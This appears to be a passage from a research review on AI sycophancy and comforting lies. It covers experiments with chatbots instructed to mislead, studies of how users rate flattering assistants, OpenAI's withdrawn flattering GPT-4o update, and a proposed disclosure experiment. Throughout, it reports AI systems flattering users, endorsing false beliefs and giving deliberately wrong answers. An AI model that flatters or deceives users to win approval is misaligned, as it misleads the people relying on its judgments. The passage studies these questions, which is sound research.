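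Participants were also bad at telling lies from mistakes. After feedback showed that the chatbot had been wrong every time, they rated the possibility that it had made mistakes at 5.7 out of 7 and the possibility that someone had instructed it to mislead them at 5.9. The chatbot could have answered correctly if the researchers had let it. This confusion makes moral judgments of real chatbots harder to predict, because people who notice a false statement may not know whether to treat it as a lie.

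None of the chatbot's false answers were meant to help anyone, so the experiments can't show whether a kind motive would reduce the loss of trust. They do suggest that the loss would depend on the person finding out that the answer was false. A host who serves an oversalted sauce learns that a chatbot's praise was false as soon as he tastes it. Maya, who asks a chatbot about her muddled conference talk, may never find out, because the audience will probably clap and a later rejection could have many causes. Without a clear sign that the praise was false, she is likely to trust the next compliment as much as the first.

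Flattery may also have helped the persuaders. When Jones and colleagues analyzed the conversations, it was the tactic most strongly associated with success, although persuaders could have been complimenting people who were already starting to agree.

### Human and machine advisers

Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment replaced some of the chatbots with people. The 263 decision-makers, recruited online, discussed their answers with either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant. The researchers gave both kinds of adviser the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer and told decision-makers only that they would talk to "an advisor". Everyone learned the correct answer after each conversation. Some advisers were right in all of the first four conversations, and others in two.

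Across all conversations, decision-makers ended up with the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. This large difference was not a reaction to the adviser being a machine. The chatbot's messages were about four times as long, and it probably knew more about physics. Whether people believed they were talking to a human or an AI seems to have mattered little. About half of the people with a human adviser thought they were talking to an AI, and they were about as likely to be persuaded as those who guessed correctly.

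An adviser's past accuracy affected decision-makers' choices much more when the adviser was a chatbot. In the last conversation, 90% of decision-makers switched to the chatbot's answer if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Decision-makers did notice the humans' errors, since they rated the less accurate advisers as more often incorrect and more deceptive, but they didn't rate those advisers as significantly less reliable.

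This is probably because the human advisers argued less well, and a good record is of limited use to an adviser who can't explain why the right answer is right. The result looks like Hidalgo's finding that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes, but that doesn't quite explain it, because so many people mistook their human adviser for a machine.

Human advisers were least persuasive when they defended a false answer that they didn't believe. All advisers had answered the questions themselves beforehand. In the last conversation, those defending a false answer persuaded 26% of decision-makers if they had originally rejected it and 43% if they had chosen it. The chatbot persuaded 63% when its answer was false. Overall, human advisers were about as persuasive against their own answers as for them, because those with a true answer did better if they had originally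 got the question wrong (74% against 56%). The difference in how belief mattered for true and false answers was borderline in the last conversation (p = 0.051) and significant across all the conversations in which the adviser disagreed (p = 0.029).

If false compliments work like false answers, a colleague who praises Maya's talk but didn't like it may sound half-hearted, and she may guess what he really thought. A chatbot's false praise may not give her that hint.

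## What users say they want from assistants and what they reward

When people describe the assistant they want, they mostly ask for accurate facts, but in experiments they often give higher ratings to an assistant that takes their side. A host could say in a survey that he wants honest answers from a chatbot and, an hour later, give a thumbs-up to its false praise of his sauce. The experimental ratings don't show that users want kind lies, because most of these users had no way of knowing that the assistant was flattering them.

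### What people ask for

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analyzed 1,500 answers to an existing survey, PRISM, which recruited English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. Respondents imagined instructing an AI model and wrote two to five sentences about how it should always behave. The table shows how many asked for qualities relevant to kind lies.

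| Quality | Share who asked for it |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 49% |
| Friendliness, helpfulness or care | 23% |
| Politeness | 22% |
| Honesty | 9% |
| Humanlike behavior | 9% |

Respondents mentioned truthfulness far more than any other quality, but the 49% who did so were not all objecting to kind lies. Most of them used words such as "factual" and "accurate", and many respondents wanted the model to admit when it isn't sure. The researchers counted honesty separately, and few people mentioned it. Respondents seem to have been thinking of invented facts rather than false praise. Someone who wants correct drug doses from a chatbot may still be happy to receive insincere compliments from it.

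A few respondents did address the conflict between truth and comfort. One wrote that although AI has no feelings, "a false compassion would go a long way". Another wanted AI to "create the illusion that it can empathize". Both knew the compassion would be false and wanted it anyway, but they were asking for a show of feeling, not for lies about their work. Others wanted the truth even if "it hurts", mostly in complaints about censorship and political correctness.

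The percentages are rough. Respondents wrote whatever came to mind first, so someone who didn't mention honesty may have taken it for granted. Two people who independently sorted a sample of the answers agreed only moderately.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, asked more directly about comfort. Their 228 American participants each described a personal situation they wanted advice on. Some rated how important it would be to get various kinds of support from someone close to them, and others rated the same for a chatbot. Those rating a person wanted much more understanding and care (a difference of 0.77 standard deviations) and much more validation (0.64) than those rating a chatbot. Both groups wanted practical information about equally.

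People say they look to friends for comfort more than to chatbots, but not everyone has a friend who can offer it. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for health and relationship advice, some participants disliked a chatbot that was "pandering" or "too pro-me". Others valued the validation, often because they had no comparable support from other people.

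None of these studies made people choose between an honest answer and a comforting one. A friend can be comforting without saying anything false, and people who want validation may assume it will be honest.

### Dishonesty and acceptable uses of AI

People object to dishonesty when they judge how others use AI. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) showed each of 589 Americans a random 12 from a list of 100 ways to use or treat AI. Participants ticked whichever of five descriptions applied to each: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. They then rated how acceptable each was, from 1 to 7.

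The researchers fitted a model to predict a use's average acceptability from the share of people who ticked each description, then tested it on uses they had left out. Risk and benefit alone explained 69.6% of the variation between uses. Adding dishonesty and the other two descriptions raised this to 91.4%.

The model predicts that a use everyone calls dishonest will score lower than an otherwise similar use that nobody calls dishonest, by about 1.2 points for personal uses and about 2.3 points for uses by organizations. Among personal uses, though, benefit counted for more than dishonesty, and a use that everyone considered beneficial would gain about 2.7 points. If comforting lies followed the same pattern, people could see one as plainly dishonest and still accept it because it helped.

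They may not follow it, though. In the dishonest cases the paper discusses, a person or company does the deceiving, for instance by training an AI on false data or by lying to an assistant. The 91.4% figure also probably overstates how well the descriptions explain acceptability, because someone who dislikes a use may tick every bad description. When the researchers gave equal weight to people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, the five descriptions explained 46.6%.

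### Answers that take the user's side

The best-known evidence that people reward flattery concerns personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. They then ran two experiments on how people judged such answers.

In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict described on Reddit. Readers there had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had generated a reassuring answer that said otherwise. Participants read either that answer or a rewritten version that said they were in the wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified,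 and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

The table shows how much higher participants rated the agreeable AI than the critical one.

| Rating | Imagined conflict | Participant's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | 9% | 9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | 13% | 13% |
| Trust in its ability and reliability | 6% | 8% |
| Moral trust | 6% | 9% |

The moral trust score averages six items, including "is truthful", "has integrity", "is considerate" and "has goodwill", so it combines integrity-based and benevolence-based trust. These moved in opposite directions when people learned about human prosocial lies. Here the combined score rose, perhaps because participants didn't think the AI had slanted its answers. Some called the agreeable AI "objective" and "fair", and people who had talked to the critical AI described it that way about as often.

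However, the critical chatbot in the live experiment was not honest, because it had to treat people's actions as unjustified whatever they had done, and some of those people were presumably in the right. Part of the agreeable chatbot's lead may therefore come from people's dislike of unfair criticism.

Tone matters too. The answers about imagined conflicts were written either in a machinelike style or like a message from a close friend. In the machinelike style, the agreeable answer scored about 0.6 points higher on moral trust than the critical one. The published regression coefficients suggest that this gap disappeared in the friendly style, mainly because friendliness raised the critical answer's rating. If so, people may trust criticism as much as reassurance when the source sounds kind.

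Ibrahim and colleagues gave people a fairer choice. In their last study, 500 people had a short conversation about a personal situation with each of three unlabeled chatbots: one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged their views. When asked which one they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. The reported test statistic implies that the rest split fairly evenly between the other two.

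People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely to say that it understood them best, but not significantly more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that its advice was the most objective. The first group's answers are better evidence of a real wish for comfort, because these users had tried the alternatives and didn't mainly justify their choice by the quality of the advice. In the earlier survey, by contrast, people said they look to friends for understanding.

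Even so, the neutral chatbot may have been a weak alternative. The researchers used a second AI call to remove any validating language from its answers, so it was probably colder than a tactful friend. A friendly chatbot that never overstated anything might have won some of the 54.6%.

### Accuracy and approval

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared how accurate an assistant was with how much people liked it. They made four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version had instructions to put accuracy above agreement but stay respectful. Two others were sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly. The last had no special instructions, which makes it the closest to an ordinary assistant.

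On standard knowledge questions, all four versions scored about the same. They differed when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. The researchers also had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should be standard, with one version each. The table shows how often each version ended up with the right answer under pressure, and how users rated it on five-point scales compared with the objective version.

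| Version | Correct under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Users rated the most accurate version lowest and trusted it about half a point less than the ordinary assistant. But they liked the strongly sycophantic version no better than the ordinary one, even though it abandoned nearly all its correct answers when challenged.

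Naveed and Fain point out that these users didn't knowingly prefer wrong answers. The users never saw the accuracy tests, and the policy questions they discussed have no agreed right answer. They may have objected to the disagreement itself or to how the assistant expressed it, and the study can't separate the two. An assistant can be honest about a four-day workweek without arguing against a user who favors it. The low ratings are therefore weak evidence that people dislike honesty.

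### How much flattery people want

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that the most flattering assistant did slightly worse than less flattering ones, which suggests that people don't simply want as much flattery as possible. The 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. For each decision, they said which way they were leaning and then, in most cases, talked to a chatbot before deciding.

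The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the person's leaning than one that opposed it. For a version instructed to be more sycophantic, the difference was 59 points. After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one for a later decision. The researchers honored that choice for some participants, so it could have real consequences.

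Participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, a borderline result. These differences are tiny, but the study would probably have detected any strong demand for extra flattery, since it included about 10,000 conversations. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already offer about as much validation as users want.

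This is consistent with the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, where a majority chose a sycophantic chatbot, because the alternatives in that study offered no validation or actively challenged the user. People may prefer some validation to none without wanting more than ordinary chatbots already give. The subject probably matters too, since a counterargument is more useful to someone choosing investments than to someone who has just fallen out with her sister.

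Developers also learn from large datasets in which people pick the better of two answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three of these datasets. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate, so a person who picks the more agreeable answer may often be picking the correct one.

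### When OpenAI changed its chatbot's personality

OpenAI released a flattering model to the public when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* dates the update to April 25, 2025. OpenAI withdrew it within days, and the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes it as "overly flattering or agreeable".

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a statement copied on its forum, OpenAI partly blamed its use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to help train its models. It said this update gave short-term feedback too much weight. The company called the resulting answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" in a passage quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. It promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to let users adjust the chatbot's behavior.

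Users quickly noticed GPT-4o's flattery, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025). In the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user complained of "absurd, unearned praise" and called it manipulation. A user may give a single compliment a thumbs-up because it can seem sincere, but can see that the compliments mean little once the chatbot praises everything.

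These complaints don't show what most users thought, since people who enjoyed the praise had little reason to post about it. The praise was also extreme. The forum user said the chatbot called people visionary or even divine, and someone who objected to that might still have accepted a smaller lie about a haircut.

Users also protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. Many complained that the new model was colder, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The company had withdrawn the flattering update to GPT-4o well before the switch, so these users missed a familiar and friendly chatbot, but not necessarily one that praised them falsely.

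Developers may struggle to make assistants warmer without making them less accurate. *“Warm” AI Chatbots Are More Likely to Lie*, from Neuroscience News, summarizes a 2026 study in Nature in which training five models to sound warmer raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warmer models were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad.

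### What a high rating leaves open

A high rating shows that a user approves of a kind lie only if the answer was a lie and the user knew it. The experiments on sycophancy don't establish either condition.

A sycophantic answer needn't be false. The chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's study favored the user's side mainly by choosing which arguments to mention, and all of them could have been true. A chatbot that tells someone she was right to skip her cousin's wedding is giving a moral opinion. It may be poor advice, but it is a lie only if the chatbot holds a different view, and none of these studies checked whether it did.

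A bigger problem is that users who rate a chatbot don't know when it has lied to them. In experiments on human prosocial lies, researchers usually tell participants that the speaker lied and then ask what they think of her. Chatbot users are more like the dinner host who is pleased to hear that his lamb was delicious. His pleasure shows that the lie worked, but not that he would have agreed to it or that he won't mind when he finds out. In the coin-flip games of Lupoli and colleagues, learning that they had been told a paternalistic lie made people less satisfied, even with a prize they preferred.

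None of these studies included a human flatterer, so the ratings can't reveal an agent effect either.

### A wish for comfort or a standard of honesty

One can still reasonably argue that the ratings reveal what people want. People can easily ask for truthfulness in a survey, where the question makes them think of facts and figures rather than times when they were upset. A user who has just described a painful argument knows better what would help her. In the study with three chatbots, people who chose the sycophantic one mostly praised its understanding, which suggests that they wanted comfort and recognized it when they got it.

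Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people may discount a chatbot's agreeable language, as an employer discounts good grades from a school where everyone gets A's. A compliment does little harm to a user who enjoys it without taking it at face value.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue instead that developers should build what people would want on reflection, which they describe as AI that is "accurate rather than flattering", even if users' immediate ratings reward something else. On this view, a rating given in ignorance is weak evidence of a user's standards. A man who gives a fake watch five stars because he thinks it's genuine isn't endorsing fakes. Likewise, participants in Cheng's experiments praised a sycophantic chatbot for objectivity it lacked, so their high ratings may partly reflect a wish for honesty.

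Kazeev and Phan would also forbid lies that help the user. They argue that an AI that learned only from results would discover that some lies work, since patients who are too confident in a treatment are more likely to keep taking it. They would allow an assistant to choose its emphasis and timing, as an honest doctor does, but not to say anything it internally represents as false.

Their argument depends on what people would say on reflection. The surveys are weak evidence of that, because respondents had little time and no specific situation to consider, and some may have given the answer that sounded most respectable. Following the rule would also mean overriding the request of the person who asked for false compassion, although he seems to have known exactly what he was asking for.

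Survey answers and ratings may conflict less than they seem to, because people answer surveys about a general policy but rate individual responses. They can favor honesty as a rule and still welcome a particular lie. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that respondents often distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do if a user asks. Someone could therefore consistently want an assistant to be honest by default and to offer comforting fictions on request.

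### A test with disclosure

Future research would help most by testing whether people still prefer flattery after they learn about it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that they may not, and came close to testing this. After the live conversations, the researchers told all participants that they had assigned the chatbot its stance and that it wasn't a real judgment of what the person had done. But participants had already given their ratings, and the researchers don't report asking for new ones. Ibrahim and colleagues also call for research on whether telling users about a chatbot's style would change their choices.

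A fuller test could use participants' own work, such as slides for a talk. The chatbot would grade each set of slides several times in response to neutral questions, similar to how the MASK test elicits a model's belief, and participants would not see the grades. The researchers would keep only the participants whose slides were consistently graded as weak. The chatbot would then tell some of them that their slides were excellent and tell others, just as warmly, what was wrong.

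Everyone would rate the chatbot's kindness, its truthfulness, and their own satisfaction, then choose whether to have the same chatbot review their next piece of work. The researchers would then reveal the hidden grades and ask the same questions again.

Suppose people rate their satisfaction at 6.0 out of 7 after false praise and 5.2 after honest criticism. If the rating for false praise falls only to 5.6 once they know about the hidden grades, they probably valued the comfort for its own sake. If it falls to 4.0, the original rating depended on believing the praise. Judgments of kindness and truthfulness could also differ, with people still finding the chatbot kind but no longer wanting its opinion.

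Revealing the chatbot's hidden grades would also tell people their slides were weak, which could lower their ratings even if they didn't mind the lie. Another group should therefore hear the same false praise and then learn only that a human expert found the slides weak, so that they could still think the chatbot made an honest mistake. If ratings fall further among people who see the hidden grades, the extra drop is a reaction to the deception. The group that received honest criticism should see the grades too, because answering the same questions twice may change people's answers.

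The researchers could also vary whether participants will give the talk again, to test whether Levine's unnecessary-harm rule holds for a chatbot's praise.

Finally, participants could choose a setting for their next review. One option would promise an accurate assessment, and the other would say that the chatbot may overstate the quality of their work to encourage them. Anyone who chose the encouraging setting would have agreed to false praise in advance, which ratings given afterward cannot show. Rejecting that setting would be harder to interpret. Praise comforts people only if they believe it, so someone who would welcome a kind lie might still reject a setting that warns them to expect one.
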